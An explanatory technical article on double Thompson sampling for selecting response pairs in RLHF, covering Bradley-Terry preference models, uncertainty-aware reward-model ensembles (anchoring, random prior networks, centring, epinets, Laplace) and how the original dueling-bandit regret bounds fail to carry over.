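# Choosing response pairs for human comparison by Thompson sampling from an uncertain reward model

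## Learning from comparisons when the reward is uncertain

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. After many thousands of such picks, the developer can train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives a response to a prompt a score, called the reward, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot's language model toward responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Double Thompson sampling is a rule for choosing which two responses the person reads. It needs a reward model that also represents how uncertain its scores are, and it is meant to get the same training value from fewer human judgments.

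Those judgments are expensive. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that a typical contract with a labelling company lasts about six weeks and that a small one costs roughly $500,000. Developers pay for comparisons anyway because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and because nobody has written a formula for what people want from a chatbot.

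### One round

A round begins with a prompt, such as a request for a packing list. The language model writes several responses, called the candidate set, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A rule selects two of the candidates, and a rater reads both and chooses one. The developer adds that choice to the data as a single bit, refits the reward model, and moves on to the next prompt.

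In practice, the rounds run in batches. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used batches of 32 prompts, with 100 candidate responses to each from Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and refitted the reward model after every batch. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 64 prompts with 16 candidates each.

A comparison gives only one bit of information, even though the person has to read two whole responses to provide it. Some labelling interfaces collect more, such as a position on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a binary signal before training the reward model. The choice of pair therefore matters a good deal, because it determines what developers can learn from that one bit.

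The simplest method is passive collection, in which the developer samples responses from the language model until two differ, then sends those two to a rater. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe this as standard practice. It doesn't use what the reward model has learned from earlier labels to choose the pair.

Getting from scores to predicted choices takes a formula, and nearly all of this work uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(y) for the reward of response y. Then

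P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Suppose y has a reward of 2 and y′ a reward of 1. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability that y is preferred to y′ is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference, so rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Refitting adjusts the network so that the choices raters made become more probable. The correction is larger when the model had given the rater's choice a lower probability. If the rater picks y, the correction widens the gap and is proportional to 0.27, the probability the model had given to the other outcome. If the rater picks y′, the correction narrows the gap and is proportional to 0.73.

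### Two ways to arrive at fifty-fifty

A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean that raters are evenly split, or that the reward model has not yet been trained on enough labels to predict their preference. Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water expresses a positive or a negative sentiment. Two of the candidate responses are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Raters would choose between these more or less at random, and collecting more labels would not change that. Two other candidates, "positive" and "Neutral.", give different answers to the question. If the reward model is uncertain which of these people prefer, a few labels will help improve its prediction.

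Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the reward function that more labels would remove. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, separates it from noise in the label by splitting the label's variance into two parts. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible given the data. If both put the probability that y wins at 0.5, the label's variance is 0.25, and all of it is noise. If one puts it at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 of that variance comes from the disagreement between the two functions, which more labels can resolve, and only 0.09 is noise. An ordinary reward model, with one score per response, would output 0.5 in both cases.

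Human comparisons are quite noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people want chatbots to draw on personal memories, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but with this much inconsistency it is hard to treat a single label as a fact about a response.

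Raters also disagree with each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of these cases came from differing tastes in length, format or level of detail, or from prompts that allowed more than one reasonable reading, and few looked like carelessness.

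The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent disagreement between raters, because it gives each response one reward for everybody. If half of all raters love terse answers and the other half hate them, the best fit gives a terse answer and a long one equal rewards. But Zhang and colleagues found that trained reward models often predicted a clear winner on pairs where raters disagreed, much as they did on pairs where raters agreed.

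A rule that selects pairs with predictions near 0.5 will use many of its comparisons on pairs like "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Avoiding this requires a separate estimate of the epistemic uncertainty.

### Acting on one plausible reward function

Bayesian methods represent epistemic uncertainty with a posterior, which assigns a weight to every reward function that might be true and shifts weight toward those that predicted the labels well. For example, there might be only two candidate functions with equal starting weights, one scoring y a point above y′ and the other scoring it a point below. A rater then picks y. The first function gave that outcome a probability of 0.73 and the second gave it 0.27, so the weight on the first rises to 0.73. If two more raters also pick y, it rises to 0.95.

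A real reward function covers every possible prompt and response, which are too many to list. Practical methods instead use a collection of plausible reward functions, usually an ensemble of small networks or another epistemic neural network.

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a method for using a posterior to choose the next action in clinical trials that compared two treatments. The learner draws one possibility at random from the posterior, acts as if it were true, observes the result, updates the posterior, and draws again. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) works through the method in the simplest setting, where each option either succeeds or fails. A version with two options illustrates most of the important ideas.

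Suppose a service can answer a question briefly or at length, and each user marks the answer they get as liked or not liked. The operator doesn't know that 70% of users like the short answer and 40% like the long one. At the start, every approval rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible for both, so a random draw of the two rates favours each answer half the time. After one user sees the short answer and likes it, a new draw still favours the long answer one time in three, so the service will probably try it soon. After ten trials of each, with seven likes for the short answer and four for the long one, about 10% of draws favour the long answer. After a hundred trials of each, with seventy likes against forty, fewer than one draw in ten thousand does.

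The service tries each option with probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best one. As data come in, that probability shrinks for the weaker options, so exploration tapers off without anyone having to decide when to stop.

Russo and colleagues show that the obvious alternative, always picking the option with the best average so far, can leave a learner stuck on the worst option. Suppose three options have true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the learner tries the worst one twice and succeeds both times. Its estimate for that option is now well above the 0.5 that the two untried options start with. Further trials only bring the estimate down toward 0.7, so the learner keeps choosing that option and never finds out about the best one.

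Exploring at random avoids the trap but wastes trials. In another of their cases, one option has succeeded in about 600 of 1,000 trials and a second in about 400 of 1,000, while a third has had only a handful of trials and also averages 0.4. Random exploration tries the second and third equally often. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, because the third could still turn out to be the best and the second almost certainly won't.

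Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate, not a plausible outcome for the next user. With a reward model, it draws a reward function and does not sample the randomness in the rater's choice. If every plausible reward function predicts an even split on a pair, the learner has no reason to explore that pair, however noisy its labels are.

### Choosing two and seeing only the winner

Raters in RLHF say which of two responses they prefer, rather than marking single responses as liked. Learning from such comparisons is a different problem, called the dueling bandit. ("Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.) In each round the learner chooses two options and observes only which one wins. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) extended the problem to cases where the best option depends on circumstances, called the "context". *Sample-Efficient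 Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets out a version for language models in which the context is the prompt and the options are the responses.

With comparisons alone, there may be no best option, because raters might on the whole prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dudík and colleagues therefore looked for a randomized way of choosing that beats or ties with every other. The Bradley–Terry formula rules out such cycles by assuming that each candidate has a numerical reward, so some candidate always has the highest reward.

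Regret is the reward of the best possible response minus the average reward of the two chosen responses, summed over all rounds. If the best response has a reward of 2 and the rater compares it with a response whose reward is 1, the round adds 0.5. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) points out that a learner gets zero regret by comparing the best option with itself, even though that comparison yields no information.

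How much regret matters depends on who reads the responses, and sometimes the reader is a customer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains its models on individual ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt out, and Liu and colleagues note that ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. That user wanted an answer, and is served worse if one of the two is a wild guess the developer was curious about. Regret is the right measure in this case, and both responses should be good.

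When a developer pays raters to compare responses, a bad response costs the developer no more than a good one. The aim is to need as few comparisons as possible before the trained model performs well. Bandit researchers call this pure exploration, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe every comparison as carrying the same penalty, whatever the quality of the options. A strange response that is probably poor but might be excellent can therefore be well worth paying a rater to label, even though it would be a bad response to show a customer.

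Even when raters are paid, some information doesn't help a learner find the best response. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that the learner can use labels to refine its estimate of the reward for a response that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor.

### Best-of-N and the win rate

To compare two ways of choosing pairs, researchers have to use the resulting reward models to shape a language model's responses. Best-of-N selection does this with little computation and without changing the language model. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Dwaracherla and colleagues used this method instead of retraining, partly because the results of retraining depend heavily on how well it is tuned. Increasing N moves the output towards responses that the reward model scores highly and away from the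 language model's usual output.

The usual yardstick is then the win rate, the average probability that a rater prefers the trained model's response to that of a fixed baseline. Dwaracherla and colleagues averaged over 2,048 prompts that they had kept out of training, with plain Gemini Nano as the baseline. A win rate of 0.5 means the two are level. Because it is an average of probabilities, a model that is slightly ahead on every prompt, at 0.6 each time, gets the same 0.6 as a model at 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.3 on the rest. (Some authors use the term differently. In *RewardUQ* it means the share of human choices that a reward model predicts correctly.)

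Both Google DeepMind experiments took these probabilities from a simulated rater, a larger reward model trained on real human preferences. The rater scores the two responses and converts the scores to a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. When the learner requests a label, the rater picks the preferred response at random according to that probability. Simulation makes it practical to repeat runs of tens of thousands of comparisons several times. But the rater follows exactly the formula the learner assumes, and it has a single set of preferences, so the disagreements between people that Zhang and colleagues counted cannot occur.

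## Building a reward model that can be sampled

Thompson sampling needs a way to draw one plausible reward function at random. An ordinary reward model, which computes the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x, can't provide this because it gives a response the same score every time. An epistemic neural network makes this possible with an extra input z, called the epistemic index, which is a random number or a list of random numbers. The network then computes r(x, y | z).

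For a fixed z, the network is an ordinary reward model that scores every response to every prompt, and changing z gives a different reward model. The developer chooses the distribution of z before training, and training changes only the network's weights. After training, the spread of r(x, y | z) across values of z estimates epistemic uncertainty.

The simplest case is an ensemble of K heads. The backbone, a large language model, turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each head is a small network that turns the embedding into a reward. Drawing a reward function means picking a head at random, so z is a whole number from 1 to K, each equally likely. Suppose three heads score two packing lists. The first head gives them 2 and 1, the second 1.5 and 1.8, and the third 0.4 and 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first list's chances of winning are 0.73,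 0.43 and 0.38. Only the first head ranks it higher, so a random draw does so with probability one third.

### Training heads that stay different

Dwaracherla and colleagues train the network for all values of z at once, by minimizing

loss = average over z of [ sum over comparisons of −ln P(rater's choice | z) ] + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

P is the probability that the network gives to the rater's choice when the index is z. The trainable weights are θ, their random values before training are θ₀, and the last term grows with the distance between the two. (Dwaracherla and colleagues print that distance without the square. The squared version is the one that Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a pipeline for collecting preference data, use for the same purpose.)

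The −ln term is the cross-entropy. If one head gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73 and another gives it 0.27, their losses are 0.31 and 1.31, and the average loss is 0.81. Training averages the losses rather than the predictions, so each head has to fit the labels by itself, as a plausible reward function should. If training scored only the average prediction, which is 0.5 here, one head could drift to an extreme as long as another balanced it.

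Each head in an ensemble has its own weights, so the loss splits into K separate problems. Without the penalty these problems would be identical, because every head has the same embeddings, labels and loss. The heads start from different random weights, but training moves them all toward the rewards that best fit the labels, and with enough steps they make nearly the same predictions. Some differences may remain where the labels don't constrain the predictions, but no term in the loss preserves them. Drawing a head at random then gives nearly the same reward function every time, so exploration stops.

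The penalty, a technique called anchoring, gives each head a different training objective because it penalizes the head for moving away from its own starting weights. Each head therefore moves only as far as the labels justify. Labels on packing lists will make the heads agree more about packing lists. If no rater has compared answers to tax questions, the heads stay closer to their random starts on that subject, and their rewards for tax answers still differ.

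Liu and colleagues print the penalty with a minus sign, but they mean a plus, because their text describes regularization toward the initial weights to keep the heads diverse. With a minus sign, the term would lower the loss as a head moved away from its initial weights, and the loss could fall without limit as the weights grew.

Anchoring only helps if the heads' starting points differ enough. If all the heads start with rewards near zero, their rewards will differ little, however strong the penalty. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore tuned the scale of the heads' outputs, trying 0.1, 1 and 10, along with the penalty strength λ. They also made λ inversely proportional to the number of labels collected. This decay, as they describe it, is needed to keep the prior fixed. Each training step uses 32 comparisons, so with 3,200 labels a step covers a hundredth of the data and should carry a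 hundredth of the penalty.

Melikidze and colleagues weaken the anchor on a different schedule, multiplying its weight by a constant after every batch of 64 prompts. They reason that the anchor matters most early on, when training steps tend to be large. For double Thompson sampling, the best constant they found was 0.999 when the chosen pairs were used to train a reward model and 0.99 when they were used to train a language model. Over one pass through their main dataset, about 950 batches, a constant of 0.999 reduces the anchor to 39% of its original weight. With 0.99, the anchor has lost 99% of its weight by the halfway point, and after that little except the limited amount of training keeps the heads different from one another.

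### Adding a random network that never trains

Asghari and colleagues build the disagreement into the reward function itself, using a method that Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer published in 2018 under the name randomized prior functions. Each member of the ensemble consists of two networks, and its reward is their sum:

r(x, y | z) = f(x, y | z) + p(x, y | z)

The network p has random weights that never change. Training adjusts only f, so that the sum predicts the labels.

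Suppose the labels imply that y is worth 0.5 more than y′. In one ensemble member, the fixed network scores y higher by 1, so the trained network learns a difference of −0.5. In another, the fixed network scores y lower by 1, so the trained network learns +1.5. Both sums are 0.5. On a prompt unlike any that raters have judged, the trained networks have not learned the right correction, so the random differences between the fixed networks remain in the sums.

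Anchoring stores the initial disagreement in weights that training can overwrite if the penalty is too weak. With a fixed network, training can cancel the network's output where there are labels, but it can't change the network itself. Each member then needs a second network, which has to run every time the first one does.

### How far apart the heads should be

Keeping the heads apart helps only if the distance between them is about right. A case with one unknown number can be solved exactly.

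Let θ be the number, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. Each of n labels equals θ plus independent normal noise, also of variance 1. (Real labels are choices between two responses, but numerical labels keep the algebra short.) The true posterior is then normal, with

mean = (sum of labels) / (n + 1)

standard deviation = 1 / √(n + 1)

Now fit an anchored head to the same labels. It starts at a value a, drawn from the prior, and minimizes the sum of (label − θ)² over the labels, plus (θ − a)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

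θ = (sum of labels + a) / (n + 1)

All the heads have the same labels, so only a differs from one head to the next. Since a has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation across heads is 1/(n + 1) instead of 1/√(n + 1).

With nine labels, the heads' standard deviation is 0.10 and the posterior's is 0.32. The posterior would need 99 labels to reach 0.10. If the nine labels sum to 9, the posterior mean is 0.9, a head that started at 1 ends at 1.0, and a head that started at −1 ends at 0.8.

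Suppose θ is the value of one response and another response is known to be worth 1.2. Under the true posterior, the uncertain response has a 17% chance of being better, so Thompson sampling should try it about one time in six. With draws from the anchored heads, it would win only about one time in 700, which is too little exploration.

The heads are too close together because their starting values represent the uncertainty in the prior but not the noise in the nine labels. Giving each head its own copy of the labels, with independent noise of variance 1 added to each label, fixes this. The numerator of a head's solution then contains n independent noise terms and the starting value a, so its variance is n + 1. Dividing the numerator by n + 1 gives a solution with variance (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1), which is the variance of the true posterior.

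Normal random noise can't be added to a label like "the rater picked y", so preference data need a substitute. One is bootstrapping, which trains each head on its own random resample of the comparisons, leaving out about 37% of them and repeating others. *RewardUQ* lists two studies that did this with ensembles of reward models. Bootstrapping fails when the labels are few and unanimous. If a topic has three comparisons and the same response won all three, every resample that includes the topic favors that response. The heads still need an anchor or a fixed random network to represent the remaining uncertainty.

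Dwaracherla and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Melikidze and colleagues and *RewardUQ* give losses without label noise or resampling, and Asghari and colleagues describe neither. In all five, the heads train on the same labels. The fixed random networks don't make up for the missing noise or resampling, because in the one-number case, a fixed value a plus a trained correction with a penalty on the correction's size leads to the same algebra as anchoring, and to the same 1/(n + 1). Liu and colleagues cite a proof that ensembles work with Thompson sampling in linear bandits, but the ensembles in that proof add noise to each member's data.

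A developer can widen the spread by hand, for instance by starting the heads further apart or multiplying their standard deviation by a constant. But the correction needed after n labels is √(n + 1), which is about 3.2 for nine labels and 10 for ninety-nine, so no single constant is right for both well-explored and barely explored responses.

It's hard to say how much this error matters in a real reward model. Real heads stop training well before they reach the minimum of the loss, and no formula gives how much a label on one response carries over to others. The error is also small where labels are scarce. After one label, the anchored heads have a standard deviation of 0.5, when the correct value is 0.71. More labels always mean a smaller spread in either calculation, so the ranking of responses by spread stays the same. The maximum-variance rule only ranks pairs by their spread, so the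 error should affect it less than Thompson sampling, which tries a doubtful response more or less often depending on the width of the spread.

### The constant that comparisons leave free

Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of a head's rewards doesn't change how well it fits the labels. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. Nothing in training forces the constant to be the same for every head.

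Suppose one head gives two responses rewards of 5 and 4, and another gives them 1 and 0. The difference is 1 under both heads, so they agree completely about the pair. But the first response's reward is 5 under one head and 1 under the other, a standard deviation of 2, so anyone looking at that response alone would conclude that its reward is very uncertain.

Melikidze and colleagues and *RewardUQ* prevent this with a second penalty, called reward centring:

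γ × (reward of the winner + reward of the loser)²

This penalty is zero when the two rewards sum to zero. Both heads in the example can shift their rewards to 0.5 and −0.5, which removes the false disagreement without changing any prediction. *RewardUQ* calls the term a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Melikidze and colleagues set γ to only 0.01. A small γ seems wise, because the penalty pulls the average reward of each pair toward zero, whether both responses are excellent or terrible.

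Whether a developer needs centring depends on how the selection rule uses the heads. Melikidze and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation of the heads' rewards for each response separately, so a constant added to all of one head's rewards distorts the uncertainty estimate. If the rule draws one head and ranks all the candidates with it, the constant shifts every candidate's reward equally and the ranking stays the same. The constant also cancels out of each head's predicted preference probabilities, so it does not affect their variance across heads. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues choose pairs in these ways, and neither team includes a centring term.

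### Three designs and their cost

The published designs differ a good deal in size.

| | Dwaracherla and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Gemini Nano, frozen | 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, frozen | 9-billion-parameter Gemma, trained through a separate head |
| Members | 10 heads | 20 heads | 100 pairs of networks |
| Hidden layers | two of 128 units | two of 128 units | fixed: two of 256 units; trained: two of 1,024 units |
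| Source of disagreement | anchoring | anchoring that fades | fixed random networks |
| Centring | no | yes | no |
| Data for each update | drawn from the latest 3,200 comparisons | drawn from all comparisons so far | the latest batch of 64 |

The number of heads limits how well an ensemble can represent small probabilities. Suppose a response has a 3% probability of being the best candidate. If each head were an independent draw from the posterior, there would be a 74% chance that none of ten heads ranked that response first, in which case Thompson sampling could not pick it until further training changed the heads. The chance falls to 54% with 20 heads and 5% with 100. However, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that performance levelled off at around ten heads. Perhaps choosing such unlikely candidates seldom helped in their experiment, or perhaps the heads were too similar for adding more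 to help.

Small heads add few parameters and little computation. On an embedding of 2,500 numbers, a head with two 128-unit layers has about 340,000 weights, so twenty of them add less than 0.2% to a 4-billion-parameter model. The backbone computes each embedding once, and all the heads use it. For their main dataset, Melikidze and colleagues estimate 600 GPU-hours for generating responses from 30 language models, another 600 for scoring every response with a simulated rater, and 32 for the whole loop of training the heads and selecting pairs. Asghari and colleagues use five times as many heads, each far larger, and put the increase in parameters at well under 5%.

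Less evidence supports using wider heads. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried up to 2,048 units per layer in a reward model with a single head and saw no substantial improvement over 128. Asghari and colleagues found that their algorithms that don't estimate uncertainty did no better with a multi-layer head than with a linear one. Neither test shows whether width improves an ensemble's uncertainty estimates.

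If a frozen backbone gives two different responses nearly the same embedding, every head will give them nearly the same reward, however many heads there are. The ensemble will then show almost no uncertainty about which response is better, even if raters have never judged anything like them. The choice of backbone therefore matters, and in *RewardUQ*, heads on a frozen backbone did much better when it was already a reward model than when it was a general language model. Melikidze and colleagues used a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as their backbone. According to *RewardUQ*, the developers of that series trained it on about 26 million preference pairs, so the heads were already relying on a great deal of preference data when they chose the first pair in a new dataset. A developer working in a specialist field, or in a language with few labels, may not have such a backbone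 to start from.

Asghari and colleagues let the backbone learn. An extra head, selected by z = 0, gives a single best estimate of the reward, and training it also updates the backbone. The hundred uncertainty networks then train on the same comparisons with the backbone held fixed, so their errors don't affect the embedding. However, the embedding they take as input keeps changing as the backbone learns. Even the fixed random networks are fixed only as functions of the embedding, so the reward they give to a particular text drifts.

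No experiment has compared the three designs under equal conditions. They differ in backbone, selection rule and whether the language model learns, so a better result from one is weak evidence about how many heads to use.

### Alternatives to an ensemble of heads

An ensemble stores a separate network for every value of the index z, while an epinet, which Osband and colleagues introduced in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), uses one small network for all values. This network takes the embedding and an index, which is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its output is added to the score of an ordinary reward model. The small network includes a fixed random part, much like the ones in the Gemma design. Because the index is continuous, an epinet can produce an unlimited number of distinct reward functions from a fixed number of weights. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a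 plain ensemble, but they cite this work as evidence that other architectures can give better uncertainty estimates for the same computation.

LoRA ensembles adapt the backbone as well as the head. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix has 128,000 entries, compared with 16 million in the matrix itself. *RewardUQ* tests a version in which each member has its own adapters and linear head, and trains with the same anchoring and centring terms as a head ensemble. Members can therefore differ in how they represent a response as well as how they score it, which avoids the limit of a frozen embedding. But because they no longer share an embedding, each member needs its own pass through the backbone. Scoring 100 candidates with ten members takes 1,000 passes instead of 100.

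Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, so that each random pattern of zeros acts as a value of z. *RewardUQ* applies it to a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no reward head. DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons, and the reward of a response is implicit in how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did. *RewardUQ* places the dropout just before the layer that predicts words, and each pattern of zeros gives a slightly different set of rewards.

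Dropout needs no extra networks, but the spread of its predictions doesn't necessarily shrink as labels come in, and Thompson sampling relies on exploration fading as evidence accumulates. In the one-number case, the model has a single weight, which dropout sets to zero 10% of the time and otherwise divides by 0.9 to keep its average unchanged. Training without a prior penalty brings the weight to 0.9 times the average label, and the predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.3 times the average label, however many labels there are. A large network has more room to adapt than a single weight does, but somebody still chooses its dropout rate.

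The Laplace approximation trains only one head and then calculates how far its weights could move without fitting the labels much worse. For a linear head, the reward is the weighted sum θ·h, where h is the embedding. The approximate posterior for θ is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, and the inverse of its covariance matrix is

H = λI + sum over comparisons of w (h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ

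Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the embeddings of the winner and the loser, and λI comes from the prior. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in the direction in which its two responses differ. The factor w equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the rater's choice, so a comparison counts for more when p is closer to 1/2. Each θ drawn from this distribution gives a complete reward function, and a developer can draw as many as they like. In the one-number case with normal noise, H is n + 1 and the standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1), which is the correct value that anchored heads fail to give.

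The calculation is practical only for a small part of the network. An embedding of 2,500 numbers gives a matrix with about 6 million entries, but a matrix for all the weights of a 9-billion-parameter model would have about 80 billion billion. The factors w also change whenever θ does, so keeping them would mean recomputing the whole sum after every update. *RewardUQ* follows an earlier study in leaving them out, so that each new comparison adds one term. This overstates how much information each comparison provides. The true w is never more than 0.25, so setting it to 1 counts a comparison with a predicted probability of 0.5 as four comparisons, and one with a predicted probability of 0.95 as about twenty-one.

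*RewardUQ* compared head ensembles, LoRA ensembles, dropout and the linear Laplace method on a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. The Laplace method scored highest in most settings, but scored below the head ensemble after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. On general-purpose backbones, LoRA ensembles and dropout did better than the head ensemble and the Laplace method, which both keep the backbone frozen. LoRA ensembles and dropout need more compute, so *RewardUQ* tested them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. The size of the backbone, and whether it had already been trained as a reward model, affected the results more than the choice of method.

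## Drawing the two responses by double Thompson sampling

A rater needs two responses to compare, but one randomly drawn reward function gives only one top-ranked response, so double Thompson sampling draws a second reward function to get the other. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) introduced the method for a small, fixed set of options that a learner can compare any number of times, such as five formulas for ranking search results. The version for language models keeps the two draws but changes almost everything else, including the parts that Wu and Liu's proofs depend on.

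### The original method

Wu and Liu don't assume that options have rewards. Their learner keeps a table of how many times each option has beaten each other option. If every win rate is equally plausible at the start, the posterior for the probability that option i beats option j is

Beta(wins of i over j + 1, wins of j over i + 1)

The Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that narrows as results accumulate. If i has won seven of its ten comparisons with j, a draw from this posterior is above 0.5 about 89% of the time. If the two have never been compared, a draw is above 0.5 half the time.

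To choose the first option, the learner draws a win probability for every pair. One option beats another in that draw if its probability of winning is above 0.5, and the learner picks the option that beats the most others. To choose the opponent, the learner redraws the probability that each other option beats the first option, and picks the one with the highest probability.

The first pick is also a candidate for its own opponent, with a fixed value of 0.5, so the learner compares it with itself if none of the fresh draws is above 0.5. Wu and Liu allow this because they want low regret, and comparing the best option with itself adds none.

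Confidence bounds restrict both choices. After t rounds, the upper bound on the probability that i beats j is

i's share of wins over j + √(α ln t / number of comparisons between i and j)

and the lower bound subtracts the square root instead. Wu and Liu set α to 0.51 in their experiments. Suppose that by round 1,000 an option has won 25 of its 100 comparisons with a rival. Its upper bound is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, so the learner treats it as losing to that rival. Only the options that could still beat the largest number of rivals can become the first pick. In the second step, the learner excludes any opponent whose lower bound is above 0.5, because that opponent almost certainly beats the first pick and another comparison would add little.

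Wu and Liu give an extreme case to show why the bounds are needed. Option 1 beats every other option, but only with probability 0.501. Option 2 loses narrowly to option 1 and beats all the others every time. In a typical draw, option 1 wins about half its match-ups and option 2 wins nearly all of its own, so the learner keeps making option 2 its first pick. It stops only when the upper bound on option 2's chance against option 1 falls below 0.5, which at this margin takes about eight million comparisons between the two. Wu and Liu report that in most practical settings the upper bounds seldom eliminated any option.

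### What Wu and Liu proved

For their proofs, Wu and Liu calculate regret from the share of the other options that each option beats, instead of from rewards. With K options and T rounds, they show that total regret is at most

O(K² log T)

where O means "up to a constant factor". The K² is there because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of options, and the learner may need about log T comparisons to rule out each wrong pair. The logarithm grows very slowly: going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles it. No algorithm can improve on log T growth, although the factor in front of it can be smaller.

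If one option beats every other, it is called a Condorcet winner, and the bound improves to

O(K log T + K² log log T)

The second logarithm comes from applying the same argument twice. An inferior option becomes the first pick only about log T times. While it is the first pick, choosing its opponent is an ordinary bandit problem. Over n rounds of that problem, a good learner tries each weak choice about log n times. Here n is about log T, so most wrong pairs get about log log T comparisons. For a million rounds, log T is 13.8 and log log T is 2.6. The number of pairs that still need log T comparisons each grows only in proportion to K.

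The constant factor can be very large because, for some pairs, it includes 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between the pair's win probability and 0.5. This term is 100 for a win probability of 0.6 and 10,000 for 0.51. The proof assumes that there are no exact ties.

### The version for language models

Dwaracherla and colleagues adapted the method as follows.

1. The language model writes N responses to the prompt, and every head scores all of them.
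2. The algorithm picks a head at random and takes the response that this head ranks highest.
3. It picks a head at random again, from all the heads, and takes that head's highest-ranked response as the opponent.
4. If the opponent is the same as the first response, it keeps the first response and repeats step 3.
5. If a set number of tries has failed to produce a different opponent, it picks one uniformly at random from the candidates.

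They set the limit at 30 tries. Once the ten heads have scored a prompt's 100 candidates, a redraw takes almost no computation because it only looks up another head's rewards. Each prompt in a batch gets its own draws, so the batch has some variety even though the reward model stays the same until the batch is finished. In Wu and Liu's experiments, their original algorithm also performed well when results arrived late.

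Both of Wu and Liu's selection steps simplify to taking the response with the highest reward, because a reward function puts all the candidates in a single order. Within one drawn reward function, that response beats the most others and is also the most likely to beat the first pick.

The trap with options 1 and 2 also disappears if the Bradley–Terry formula holds. If option 2 beats the others nearly every time, its reward is far above theirs. Option 1 has a slightly higher reward than option 2, so it must also beat the others nearly every time. Leaving out the confidence bounds, as Dwaracherla and colleagues do, is therefore less risky than with a table of unrelated win rates.

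Melikidze and colleagues use the same redraws and random fallback, but draw each candidate's reward separately instead of applying one head to all of them. Liu and colleagues first define the rule over every text the language model could write. Nobody can search that set, so in practice they take the highest-ranked response from a sample, as Dwaracherla and colleagues do.

### Why the old bounds do not apply

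Wu and Liu's proofs rely on counts of how often each pair of options has been compared. In RLHF, nearly every prompt is new and comes with its own candidates. A prompt with 100 candidates has 4,950 possible pairs and gets one label, so a table of wins would be almost entirely empty. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, give this as the reason the 2016 algorithm cannot be modified for problems where the options change from round to round. A reward model avoids this problem by generalizing from one response to another, but then it matters how well the model generalizes, which Wu and Liu's proofs don't cover.

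The posterior also differs, because a Beta distribution is the exact posterior for a win rate with a uniform prior, while an ensemble of heads only approximates a posterior.

The logarithmic bound would not hold even with a perfect reward model, because the redraws forbid comparing a response with itself. Suppose the learner has found the best response to every prompt, and the runner-up's reward is always 0.2 lower. Every comparison must still include a response other than the best, which adds at least 0.1 to the regret. After 10,000 comparisons the added regret is at least 1,000, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This regret is harmless when the raters are paid, since comparing a response with itself would waste their time. But it means Melikidze and colleagues are too generous when they credit double Thompson sampling with a no-regret guarantee, for which they cite Wu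 and Liu.

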